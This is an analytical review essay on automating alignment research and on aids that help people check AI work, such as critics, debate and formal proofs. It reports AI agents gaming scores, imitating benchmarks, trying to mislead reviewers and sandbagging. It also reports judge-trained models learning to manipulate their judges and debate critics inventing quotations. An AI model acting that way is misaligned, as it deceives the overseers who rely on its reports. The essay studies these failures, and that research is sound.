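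This inspection was fairly easy. Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' methods than they would have needed to come up with them. Delegation is most useful when, as here, it saves a lot of time and the results are easy to check. But they had chosen the problem, built the tests and worked on it themselves, so they knew the task about as well as anyone could. They expect the agents' ideas to become harder to verify if the agents are rewarded only for results.

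### Ten known failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents a more practical job. For each of ten common faults in AI models, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train the fault out of a small open model. They worked until they stopped making progress, for up to 48 hours. Each attempt trained the model for about half an hour on a single chip. The agents then saw the score, shared what they had learned and tried something else. Across all runs, the study produced 1,601 methods.

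Each fault had three to five benchmarks. If the untrained model scores *b* on a benchmark and the trained model scores *s*, where 1 is perfect, the share of the gap that the method has closed is

(*s* − *b*) / (1 − *b*).

A method that raises a score from 0.5 to 0.8 therefore closes 60% of the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks using the geometric mean, which gives lower scores to methods with uneven results. Suppose a method closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third. The ordinary average is 63%, but the geometric mean, the cube root of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, is only 43%. A method that closes 60% on all three would score higher. A method that leaves one benchmark no better than before scores zero overall.

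The table shows the agents' best result for each fault.

| Fault | What the model does wrong | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Under pressure, contradicts what it says when asked neutrally | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in the material it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
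| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or acts on personal information where it should not | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

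### What each safeguard checked

After April's surprises, the August study had many more safeguards.

| Safeguard | What it checks |
|---|---|
| Several benchmarks, combined by geometric mean | The method does more than suit one test |
| Capability tests | The model has not become much worse at general knowledge, maths or following instructions |
| A written description before training | The agent has not made up its reasoning after seeing the result |
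| AI review of the code | The method uses no benchmark data, copies no stronger model and matches its description |
| A hidden benchmark | The improvement carries over to a test that the agents never saw |
| Conversations with an AI auditor | The fault is also less severe in newly invented situations |
| A repeat on a larger model | The method works beyond the model it was developed on |
| AI review of the agents' records | The agent did not cheat along the way |

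The hidden benchmark matters most for judging the results. The best method for each fault was typically the best of about 150, so luck probably raised its score. If 150 methods were equally good and the random error in their scores had a standard deviation of three points, the top score would be about eight points too high. But luck on one test doesn't carry over to another, and the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten faults. If the methods did nothing, the chance of this would be about one in a thousand. For power seeking and privacy, the hidden test was a weaker check because it came from a benchmark that the agents were also optimising. Using several benchmarks also seems to have been important, because improvements did not carry over when agents optimised only one.

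The capability tests were much looser. The appendix to Chen and colleagues' study shows that the models became worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Every method still passed, because the test used only 200 prompts and could not reliably detect a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points. Any one of these drops could be chance, but it is hard to explain all ten that way. The methods very probably did make the models worse at following instructions, and the test failed to detect it each time.

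Most of the other checks relied on Anthropic's own models. Claude Opus 4.8 did the research, reviewed the code and confirmed the cases of cheating, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out the audits and judged them. An error that these models all tend to overlook could pass every one of those checks, just as ten favourable papers can share a false assumption. People did check the benchmarks, reading roughly 25 examples and 25 model responses for each before accepting it. Checking benchmarks is a much better use of people's time than reading 1,601 methods, but it makes the results depend on whether the benchmarks are good.

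After each run, an AI monitor read the agents' records, including their written reasoning, and passed suspicious ones to Claude Opus 4.8, which reviewed them in full and confirmed cheating in 39 cases, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted the same method, hoping to score higher by chance. In ten it built training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer. Some did more than one. One resubmission reached the top three for its fault, but none of the 39 was the method that Chen and colleagues reported. The true rate is probably higher, because the monitor may have missed some cases. If it caught only half, the rate would be about 5%.

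None of these safeguards would expose an agent that deliberately did worse than it could, because a score doesn't show how much better a method could have been. frmsaul notes that OpenAI has already caught its GPT-6 Astra model underperforming in this way on safety research tasks.

### Ideas from 28 researchers

For comparison, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had published on at least one of the ten faults. Each person had up to eight hours, and their ideas covered seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. On jailbreaks, the best human idea closed 10% of the gap and the agents' best method closed 67%. On sycophancy, the best human idea closed 12% and the agents' best method closed 26%.

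But the human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing their scores. This put them at a disadvantage, because a method scores zero if it fails to improve even one benchmark. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both passed the capability tests and scored above zero. An agent whose method scored zero could find out which benchmark it had failed to improve and try again. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison. They add that researchers at leading AI companies, with more time and resources, might have had stronger ideas.

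The agents seem to have won mainly by refining familiar ideas. On deception, the best human idea and the best agent method both centered on training the model to answer under pressure as it does without pressure. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods followed an approach from a single earlier paper.

Human research directions did not improve the results. In 30 runs, the agents had to start from one of the human ideas, which they could later change or abandon. They did about as well as in 30 runs where they chose their own direction. Chen and colleagues conclude that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers, but they point out that this doesn't test whether human ideas help, because all the agents had first read a survey of published research, which contained many human ideas. When the researchers removed the survey from a run on sycophancy, the share of the gap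 that the agents closed fell from 29% to 21%, although one run is weak evidence.

In April, by contrast, different starting points had helped a lot. The survey may explain the difference, since it had already given the August agents plenty of places to start. People chose the faults, benchmarks and rules in every run, so neither experiment tested whether agents could do this themselves.

### Training a model as capable as the agent

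In both experiments, the agents mostly worked on models far weaker than themselves. If companies hand alignment research over to agents, the agents will have to align models at least as capable as they are. Chen and colleagues made an early attempt at this by giving Claude Sonnet 5 an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, to align. This version had received some initial training relevant to alignment, but lacked most of what Anthropic normally adds.

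Sonnet 5 could create training data but could not invent new training methods. It had to reduce all ten faults together, because fixing one can worsen another. The researchers also rejected any solution that made the model refuse more harmless requests or become more aware that it was being tested. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best solution closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on the AI audit, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8.

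The solution used only about 2,400 training examples, which suggests that a small amount of well-chosen data can have a large effect. But Sonnet 5 had optimised the model for the same audit that supplied the final score, and 65% was the best of its attempts, so the comparison probably overstates how well the solution works. The audit also covered only the ten faults. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the result doesn't directly apply to a model's overall alignment. They also did not test whether the improvement would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

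### Faster research inside AI companies

AI companies also use agents for research that is mostly not about alignment. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, unaided, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours. Success rates vary widely by type of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

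Researchers chose which tasks to delegate, so agents can't necessarily do 46% of all research of that length. Agents also needed more help on longer tasks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that, in earlier OpenAI data, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

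In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic as a whole was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central figure as 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

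METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If the pace doubled, then without AI it would have risen to only about 1.2 times the old rate. Outsiders can't check the guess properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Both companies' figures are about research in general and don't show how much AI speeds up alignment research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to more complex work.

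METR and Anthropic found it harder to agree on a question without a clear answer. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low. But even after seeing the private version of the company's report and a lot of its internal data, METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

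### Where AI is good, or where success can be measured?

A person working with AI seems to save the most time in fields she doesn't know well, as long as she knows what she wants. But the largest demonstrated gains from autonomous alignment research agents come from tasks where results can be checked with a score. The two patterns are compatible. Most of the August agents' 1,601 methods were not worth using, and the score made it easy to discard them. A person in an unfamiliar field has no comparable way to filter out the AI's bad answers.

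It is less clear why the agents' successes are concentrated on scored tasks. AI may be better at those tasks, or it may be equally good at others where nobody can demonstrate its success. Understanding AI notes that most AI benchmarks use well-defined, self-contained and easily verified tasks. If an agent wrote an argument about whether a model was safe to release, no benchmark would record whether the argument was excellent or terrible. The lack of demonstrated gains on fuzzy tasks is therefore only weak evidence that AI is bad at them.

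Tasks that are easy to measure can still be hard for AI. People can check code by running it, but OpenAI's agents failed at three-quarters of the tasks that involved writing code to run finished models.

A score can greatly increase what an agent achieves, even if the agent itself is no more capable, because it lets the agent try many ideas and keep the best. Suppose an agent tries 150 ideas, each with a 2% chance of working. With a perfect score, it has a 95% chance of finding at least one that works. With no way to tell which ideas work, it has to pick one at random, and its chance of success is 2%. Now suppose a human judge approves every idea that works but also 10% of those that don't. On average she will approve three good ideas and about 15 bad ones, so an approved idea has only about a one in six chance of working.

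Anthropic suggests that the number of ideas might make up for the agents' lack of "research taste", the sense of which ideas are likely to work. In this example it does, but only when the score is reliable. With the human judge, more ideas would increase good and bad results in the same proportion.

The August study gives some evidence that feedback mattered this much. The agents took 14.5 hours to overtake the best human idea on jailbreaks and 9.7 hours on deception, even though they saw a score after every attempt. If they had submitted one untested idea for each problem, as the human researchers did, they might well have lost. But on reward hacking, they were ahead almost immediately.

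If so, the agents' results are weak evidence of how they would do on fuzzy tasks, where they would lose both the check on their work and the feedback that improved it. Anthropic hopes that better weak-to-strong methods could eventually train agents to judge fuzzier work, but people would then need a way to check those judgements.

Automated researchers could immediately help the alignment researcher whose agent broke a rule in 48% of runs. They could try hundreds of ways to lower that rate, and she could test the best one on scenarios she had hidden from them. She could confirm that the rate had fallen without understanding the method. But she would still have to judge whether her scenarios resembled the situations in which breaking the rule would be dangerous, and the lower rate would not help her decide that.

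## Can people be helped to check work they do not understand?

An AI critic, a debate between two AIs or a better display can help people check work they don't understand by exposing errors they would have missed. But these aids can also mislead, and people who had them were often no more accurate than if they had copied the AI's answer. Computer-checked proof works far better, but only for claims that somebody can state exactly in mathematics, and few claims about the safety of AI systems meet that condition.

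### Non-experts, experts and an AI in between

To find out whether an aid works, researchers need questions that its users can't answer but somebody else can. Cotra proposed the usual design, *sandwiching*, in 2021. Non-experts use an AI to answer questions outside their knowledge, and experts grade the results. The AI is "sandwiched" because it knows more than the non-experts and less than the experts. The non-experts stand in for people who have to oversee an AI that knows more than anyone.

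In an early version that Bowman and colleagues ran in 2022, people who could talk to a language model answered exam questions and questions about stories more accurately than either the people or the model alone. But when Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data in *Confirmation bias*, they found that participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to get the exam questions right. This may be because harder questions led to longer conversations, but Recchia and colleagues suspect that many people gave their own answer when they knew it and copied the model's when they didn't.

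Suppose someone knows the answers to 30 questions out of 100, and a model gets 70% right both on those 30 and on the other 70. If she copies the model's answer only when she has none of her own, she gets 79 right, nine more than the model alone, without judging any of the model's answers. She loses this advantage if the model also gets all 30 of those questions right.

### Checking advice that is usually right

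Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own, with questions on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Every question had two possible answers. The AI was right 75% of the time, and participants knew that it was usually but not always right.

In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions, asked GPT-3.5 about them and then answered again. They spent about seven minutes on each question. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both answers. In the second, 106 freelancers worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they gave an initial opinion, read an answer by GPT-4 and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes without using other AI. GPT-4 also wrote a list of things to look up, which half of them received. For one translation question, the list included two Lojban verbs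 that the possible answers used for "cry".

| Experiment | Help | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| First | None (initial answers) | 55% |
| First | Conversation with the AI | 69% |
| First | Conversation, plus arguments for both answers | 73% |
| Second | Online research only (10 extra people) | 73% |
| Second | The AI's answer and online research | 74% |
| Second | The same, plus a list of things to look up | 73% |
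| Both | Copying the AI every time | 75% |

No group did better than someone who accepted every answer without reading it, even in the second experiment, where each person did up to 16 hours of research.

Some people did catch errors. In the first experiment, participants were right 72 times when the model's original answer was wrong. In 20 of these cases, the model switched to the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, people caught it contradicting itself or worked out the answer from what it told them. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions may stop working on more capable models, which could be wrong without contradicting themselves.

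Reading arguments for both sides made people more accurate when the model was wrong, but the overall difference in accuracy, between 69% and 73%, could be due to chance. The list of things to look up didn't help, perhaps because experts judged only about 40% of its suggestions likely to be useful.

Online research made people more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. This also happened in a later group who were paid $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. A wrong answer usually contains many true statements, and people may have counted each one they confirmed as support for the conclusion.

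The questions weren't too hard for a non-expert with a search engine. Of the ten people who never saw an AI answer, two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 participants who did. Two others scored 58% and 50%, and ten people are too few for a firm comparison. The models date from 2023, and research questions rarely come with two answers to choose from. But checking an AI that is right three times out of four is a realistic test, and participants failed it even though they were careful and paid.

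### AI critics

A person who can't find an error may still recognise it when somebody points it out. The alignment researcher didn't know that grouped runs need special treatment, but she does know that her 400 runs came from 20 scenarios. If a second AI objected that the analysis ignores this, she could confirm immediately that the runs are grouped and look up whether that matters.

OpenAI trained such a critic for computer code, as McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) describe in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. Contractors planted subtle bugs in code written by ChatGPT and described each one. They then rated several AI models' critiques of the code, and OpenAI used the ratings to train the critic. Because the contractors knew where the planted bugs were, they could tell whether a critique had found them.

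The critic caught many more planted bugs than experienced contractors did, although the contractors typically spent 50 minutes on each review. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time. It also found hundreds of errors in training data that earlier raters had called "flawless". But it also invented bugs, and longer critiques contained more real problems and more false alarms. Contractors who started from the critic's draft caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and included fewer invented ones, so they contributed mainly by removing false alarms. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python, and newcomers would probably have been worse at this.

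An invented example shows how much false alarms matter. Suppose a critic flags 80% of wrong outputs and 25% of right ones. If 20 of every 100 outputs are wrong, it flags 16 wrong ones and 20 right ones. A person who understands none of the outputs could discard all 36, and only about 6% of those she kept would be wrong, though she would also lose 20 good ones. If the AI improves until only four outputs in 100 are wrong, the same critic will flag about three wrong ones and 24 right ones. Nearly nine in ten of its flags will then be false alarms, and she may reasonably start to ignore them.

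More recent experiments use a weaker AI in place of the person, which makes them cheaper to run. In *When does debate help a weak judge?* (June 2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal had one AI propose a solution and another review it, free to agree or disagree. A weaker AI then judged whether the solution was right. On logic puzzles, Google's and Anthropic's weaker models were about 11 percentage points more accurate with the review than without it. Without the review, Anthropic's had accepted every solution. The gains came mostly from rejecting more wrong solutions, without rejecting more right ones. Further rounds of argument added little, and the weakest judges hardly benefited.

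The judges seem to have largely copied the critic, although Elasky and colleagues had told them to verify the solutions themselves. By one measure, a mid-sized judge was 88% accurate when the critic was right and 47% accurate when it was wrong. The researchers suspect that most of the benefit came from the critic being better at the task. A person who copies a good critic also makes fewer mistakes, but she is no more able to check the critic than she was to check the original work.

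### Debate before a less informed judge

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to keep AIs honest. Two AIs argue in front of a judge who knows less than they do, and each tries to win by exposing flaws in what the other says. The judge doesn't need to understand the whole subject if the debaters can narrow their disagreement to a point she can settle. The hope is that a true position is easier to defend than a false one, so that the best way to win is to tell the truth.

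*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reviews early results with human judges, which were mixed. Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that short debates did not make judges significantly more accurate. A year later, Michael and colleagues found that debates between skilled people helped judges but debates between copies of GPT-4 did not. In 2024, Khan and colleagues got better results with AI debaters that could read a text the judge couldn't see. This gave the debaters an advantage, because they could settle a dispute by quoting the text. A judge who doesn't understand statistics has a different problem, because she could read a whole analysis and still not see what is wrong with it.

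*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) was the first clear sign that training models to win debates could help judges. Later work has mostly been about training.

### Training that makes errors persuasive

A model trained on a judge's approval can learn to persuade the judge instead of solving the problem. Wen and others showed in 2024 that training on human approval can make wrong answers more convincing. In 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind showed the process in detail, with an AI as the judge.

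Researchers trained a model on competition maths problems and rewarded it whenever a weaker model judged its solution correct. Only the researchers had the answers. The model's accuracy rose at first, then fell while the judge's approval kept rising, so somebody who saw only the approval scores would have thought that training was going well. The model had learned to declare problems flawed, to write in an authoritative tone and to insert text that imitated the judge's own comments. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such imitations. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

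The researchers then added a critic, the same model in a different role, whose reward rose as the judge's approval fell. The table shows each method's highest accuracy on problems the model hadn't trained on.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Weaker judge alone | 72.6% |
| Weaker judge after a debate | 74.7% |
| The correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore recovered 45% of the gap between training on the judge's opinion and training on the truth. The gain of two points is small, but accuracy also stayed near its peak as training continued. That is useful on a task without an answer key, where nobody would know when accuracy had peaked and training should stop.

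The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, and the model's accuracy collapsed. A limit of up to 150 words fixed this, but the critic still wrote in capitals about catastrophic flaws. With an even weaker judge, it invented quotations. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a blog post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, accept some dishonesty from the critic. They keep only the first solution and compare the critic to a lawyer, who argues one side whatever the truth. But they worry that the word limit may also exclude subtle, valid objections. They add that debate can't be relied on if both AIs are already misaligned, because the two could collude to fool the judge.

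Wells and colleagues (2026), in *RL on Debate Games shows Proposal Accuracy uplift alongside Judge Hacking*, found much the same with other models. Solutions became more accurate during training, but a weak judge increasingly rejected correct ones. In longer debates, the critic learned to agree with the solution at first, then attack it in its last turn, when nobody could reply.

It isn't clear how much of debate's benefit comes from the competition. In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) chose the most successful of many sampled arguments instead of training the models. More rounds of debate made the judge harder to exploit, but selecting the strongest critic as well as the strongest solution had no measurable added benefit. Jacob Pfau, one of the researchers, later found that averaging over several ordinary critiques helped a lot, while picking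 the harshest usually helped little. If this holds more widely, a person might do better to ask for several independent reviews than to set up a debate.

All of these training experiments used AI judges and problems with checkable answers. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) know of no documented case of a leading AI company using such methods in production. Companies don't publish everything about how they train models, so this may be out of date.

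### Changing what people see, and when

Research on automation bias suggests simpler remedies, which change how people receive the AI's answer. These remedies can make people less likely to follow bad advice, but they often take more time or make people reject good advice too.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025) tested ten conditions in which people judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. The study's AI fact-checker was right 88% of the time and individual people 75%. But people did better than the fact-checker on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, so the study looked at how to help people check those sentences.

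Showing people only the fact-checker's search results and quotations from web pages worked best. When the fact-checker's verdict was right, people's accuracy rose from 71% to 79%. When the verdict was wrong, their accuracy did not fall (64%, compared with 62% without help). When people also saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict, they were right 86% of the time if the verdict was right, but did significantly worse than unaided people if it was wrong. A display of two opposing arguments avoided that harm, but people who saw it did no better than unaided people even when the fact-checker was right.

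Jain and colleagues accepted the fact-checker's confident verdicts and gave the remaining claims to people, along with evidence. This combination was 91.3% accurate, better than the fact-checker or the people alone. However, once people had more practice, they no longer benefited from the evidence, and the full display, with the verdict and a confidence score, made them less accurate. The method also depends on sources that a layperson can read and trust, such as a web page that confirms a date. No such source exists for checking whether 20 test scenarios resemble the situations in which an AI agent would do real harm.

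Another remedy is to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that interventions of this kind can reduce over-reliance. But participants in both of Recchia and colleagues' experiments gave their own view first and still followed the AI. In the earlier experiment, only 55% of their first answers were correct, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, so they had little reason to stick to them. Answering first probably works best for people who know the subject. The alignment researcher would first need the forty hours of textbook study that she was using AI to avoid.

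One possible compromise is to offer people several answers. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) tested this on tasks such as spotting unsafe plans and detecting lies by AI models. The study had 416 people judge 3,957 items and took a vote of three people on each. Without help, the votes were right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 65.3%. The people and the model made different mistakes, so someone who always knew which to believe would have scored 78%.

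Other participants saw up to three possible answers from Sonnet, in random order, with a reason for each. Their overall accuracy was 61.7%, about the same as without help. But on the questions that Sonnet got wrong by itself, their accuracy was 20.6%, compared with 36.7% without help. On the questions it got right, their accuracy was 7.3 points higher. People with this help made errors more like Sonnet's, which made them less useful as checkers. Shi and colleagues caution that they compared groups, so they can't be sure that the help caused the difference. They also found that people who took much longer were not reliably more accurate.

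Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and others in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. Accountability gives people a reason to look for errors but not the knowledge to recognise them, so it should help most where people already have that knowledge.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics offers the best case of trusting an argument without understanding it, because a computer can check every step of a proof written in the language Lean. A researcher who claims to have settled the Exponential Time Hypothesis, for example, can write the proof in Lean. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of finding out whether some choice of true or false for each variable makes a given logical formula true. A formula with *n* variables has 2ⁿ possible choices. Under the hypothesis, even the best method needs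 time that grows exponentially with *n*.

The proof checker Lean accepts a proof only if each step follows from the axioms or from earlier steps. Readers who can't follow the argument can therefore still rely on it, regardless of the author's competence, honesty or skill at persuasion. They still need to know that the proof adds no assumptions of its own (Lean can list any it uses) and that the formal statement means what they think it means.

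A small slip in the statement could make the proof worthless. Suppose somebody offered a Lean proof that the hypothesis is false, but the statement measured a formula by its length in bits instead of its number of variables. A thousand variables need names about 10 bits long and a million need about 20, so the length grows faster than the number of variables. Measured against length, even trying all 2ⁿ ways to set n variables would count as taking less than exponential time. Lean would accept a proof of this, but the proof would not refute the hypothesis. Only somebody who knows the field is likely to notice such a slip. But a statement is usually much shorter than its proof, and one specialist can check it for everybody.

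The alignment researcher could ask for a Lean proof that her code correctly calculates a 95% interval for 400 independent runs. Even with a flawless proof, her interval would be about three times too narrow, because her runs are not independent. No proof about the code can show this, because it depends on how she collected her data.

Most claims in alignment research are harder still to state formally. A proof that an agent will never deceive its users would need the right definition of deception, an exact description of every situation the agent might meet, and a usable mathematical account of how it behaves. Programmers can write down what a sorting program should do and check the code against it. But developers don't write a modern AI model's behaviour line by line, and they can't yet work it out from the numbers that training produces. Companies also usually need to know a probability,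 such as the risk that a new model is scheming, and they have to estimate it from experiments that a proof can't replace.

### Learning from easier tasks

Where nobody can state a claim formally, Bowkis and colleagues see two main ways to get reliable work from AI agents, and they have doubts about both. One is to train agents on related tasks that people can grade and hope that the skill carries over. For example, a company might want an agent to design experiments that reveal whether a model is honest. It could train the agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, since those predictions are easy to grade. But if the tests measure honesty badly, the agent may learn only to predict the results of bad tests. The company also couldn't check whether the skill had carried over, because it would have to grade the harder task, which it can't do.

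AI models already write well, but this doesn't reassure Bowkis and colleagues that skill at gradable tasks spreads to fuzzy ones, because writing is a fuzzy task that people can judge. Pfau, a co-author of the paper, fears that the skill may carry over less well in future. Models can learn how proofs relate to explanations in ordinary language because people have published many examples of the two together, but nobody has written such examples for work beyond human ability.

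### Splitting a judgement into parts

The other way is to split a task that nobody can grade into parts that people can grade, as debate is meant to do. Bowkis and colleagues' first doubt is that some parts will still need judgement. For example, a safety assessment might cite an experiment on a small model that researchers deliberately trained to misbehave. Somebody has to decide how much the experiment shows about a far more capable model, and experts may disagree even when that is the only question they have to answer. Splitting the task still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true in alignment research.

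It may also be hard to find all the parts that need judgement. Pfau points out that an AI writing research code makes dozens of small choices, such as what to plot and which patterns are worth mentioning. People don't have time to check them all.

People may also leave the judging to the AI. Shi and colleagues tested a method in which Gemini split each question into parts, suggested answers where its confidence was high and left the rest to a person. On questions about different cultures, it supplied answers to 96% of the parts, so people mostly reviewed its work. Across all the tasks, people using this method were right on 21.8% of the questions that Gemini got wrong by itself, compared with 36.2% for people without help.

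Bowkis and colleagues also doubt that current methods can combine the answers when they are uncertain and related to one another. In the original form of debate, the parts are steps in a deductive argument, so the conclusion is right if every step is right. The parts of a safety assessment are probabilities. Suppose that a model is safe only if ten claims are all true, and that reviewers correctly judge each one to be 90% likely. If the claims are independent, the chance that all ten are true is 35%. If they are always either all true or all false, it is 90%, and if no two of them can be false at once, it is zero. Reviewers could therefore judge every claim correctly and still not know whether the model is probably safe.

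Asking how each pair of claims is related would help, but it wouldn't be enough, because three claims can be related even when no two of them are. If you toss two fair coins and note whether they match, you can work out any one of these three facts from the other two, but you can't infer anything about one from just one other. Claims about an AI system could be connected in the same way, and ten claims form 45 pairs but more than a thousand groups of two or more.

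Bowkis and colleagues suggest reducing the number of findings that people have to combine. An agent would replace a large body of research with a few new studies, and a second agent would try to predict the conclusions of the original research from those studies alone. The first agent would be scored on how accurate those predictions were. People could then read everything the assessment relied on. But if the original research all rested on the same false assumption, the first agent could get a perfect score with new studies that repeated the mistake.

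## How should alignment research be divided between people and AI?

People should give AI the alignment research whose results they can test, and judge for themselves what those results imply about more capable systems. Most sides of the debate could accept this division for today's AI. They disagree about when AI could take over the rest, and about what to do if there isn't time to find out.

### Building a replacement

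In 2023 OpenAI set up a team under Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever to solve alignment for superintelligence within four years. The AXRP podcast episode *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) describes the team's plan to build a trustworthy AI alignment researcher as good as a human one and have it solve the rest of the problem.

Leike, now at Anthropic, still favours this plan. In his 2026 essay *Alignment is not solved*, he argues that the problem increasingly looks solvable. Early in 2025, he was nervous because models trained heavily by trial and error were cheating on tests and lying. Anthropic then measured its models by having one AI try to provoke misbehaviour and another judge the responses. By this measure, the models it released in September and November were much better aligned than those it released in May, and fairly simple changes to the training were very effective.

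Claude was also writing almost all of the alignment team's research code and doing most of the reading of test transcripts. It had passed the team's brainstorming interview. In an informal poll, alignment managers said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. A manager who would give up a quarter of the team must think that AI makes the rest at least a third more productive. Leike expects the remaining steps to be gradual, so that safeguards can improve along with the models.

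This is good evidence that companies can reduce the misbehaviour they measure. But the overselling that Redwood Research described came mostly from two models of this period, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, which seemed much less aligned on hard tasks than Anthropic's reports suggest. Redwood gives a roughly 70% chance that this behaviour will be greatly reduced within a year on comparable tasks, but predicts that similar behaviour will very likely persist on tasks where human experts often disagree, the tasks that matter most for a full handover.

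Carlsmith agrees with Leike about the goal. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, he argues that building an AI that safely matches the best human alignment researchers is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence. If people could build the superintelligence without help, they could build the AI researcher first and then have its help. He adds that people could keep supervising such an AI, so building one doesn't commit them to a complete handover.

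His plan is to automate empirical research first, because people can test it, and then use it to find better ways of evaluating conceptual research. For example, a company could keep recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data. Physicists from other fields would then try to reproduce those results with the AI's help. This would test whether a method of oversight lets people reach correct answers they couldn't have judged alone.

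Carlsmith wants people to evaluate the process behind the research as well as the research itself. Detailed, consistent work is good evidence if the researcher couldn't have faked it, but a superintelligence could. People therefore need to know how an AI behaves when they can't check its answers. They might train it on easy problems and test whether it stays honest on harder ones they can still grade. That would give them evidence about its behavior on problems they can't grade. This doesn't work if the AI is scheming and can tell which problems people can grade. It is also uncertain whether lessons from testing an AI on string theory would apply to a safety assessment, where experts agree much less about what good work looks like.

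### Trusting advisers that know more than their judges

Joshua Clymer, another AI safety researcher, compares AI with the people it would replace rather than requiring perfection. In *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?* (2025) and its follow-up, *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* (2025), he argues that a company should hand over work when the AI would reach better conclusions than people, is at least as trustworthy as they are, and will remain so as its work becomes more complex.

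To meet the first condition, people would grade how the AI investigates a question, including whether it responds sensibly to new evidence. They would choose questions they have no strong opinions about, such as how student loan policies affect university enrolment, so that the AI doesn't learn to agree with them. The company could then ask several separately trained AI advisers whether to deploy a model. To test whether the training worked, the company could withhold everything after 2020 from the AI's training data and see whether the AI predicted later events and rediscovered later research.

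In the discussion of Clymer's first post, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that people who can't tell good alignment arguments from bad ones will train AI to exploit their mistakes. He imagined a foundation that is wrongly confident that advanced AI is decades away. It holds essay contests to find its own errors, but its judges always give the prize to someone who reassures them. He asked how such judges could train an AI to tell them they are wrong.

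Clymer suggested a chain of AIs that imitate experts. An AI that imitates three months of an expert's work would build and check one that imitates six months, and so on, so that no step requires much extra trust. A critic replied that many problems can't be split among copies like this, and that a similar earlier experiment had failed. Clymer conceded that the scheme was far from optimal and said he expected AI to improve by other means.

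The test on withheld data is a better answer to Yudkowsky. If an AI kept predicting events that surprised the foundation, the foundation would have a reason to listen that didn't depend on its judges' taste in essays. But a good forecasting record can't show that an AI is honest about whether its successor is safe. Clymer accepts that his plan fails if the AI is scheming, and he considers preventing scheming the main job left for human researchers.

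### A good record on the wrong tasks

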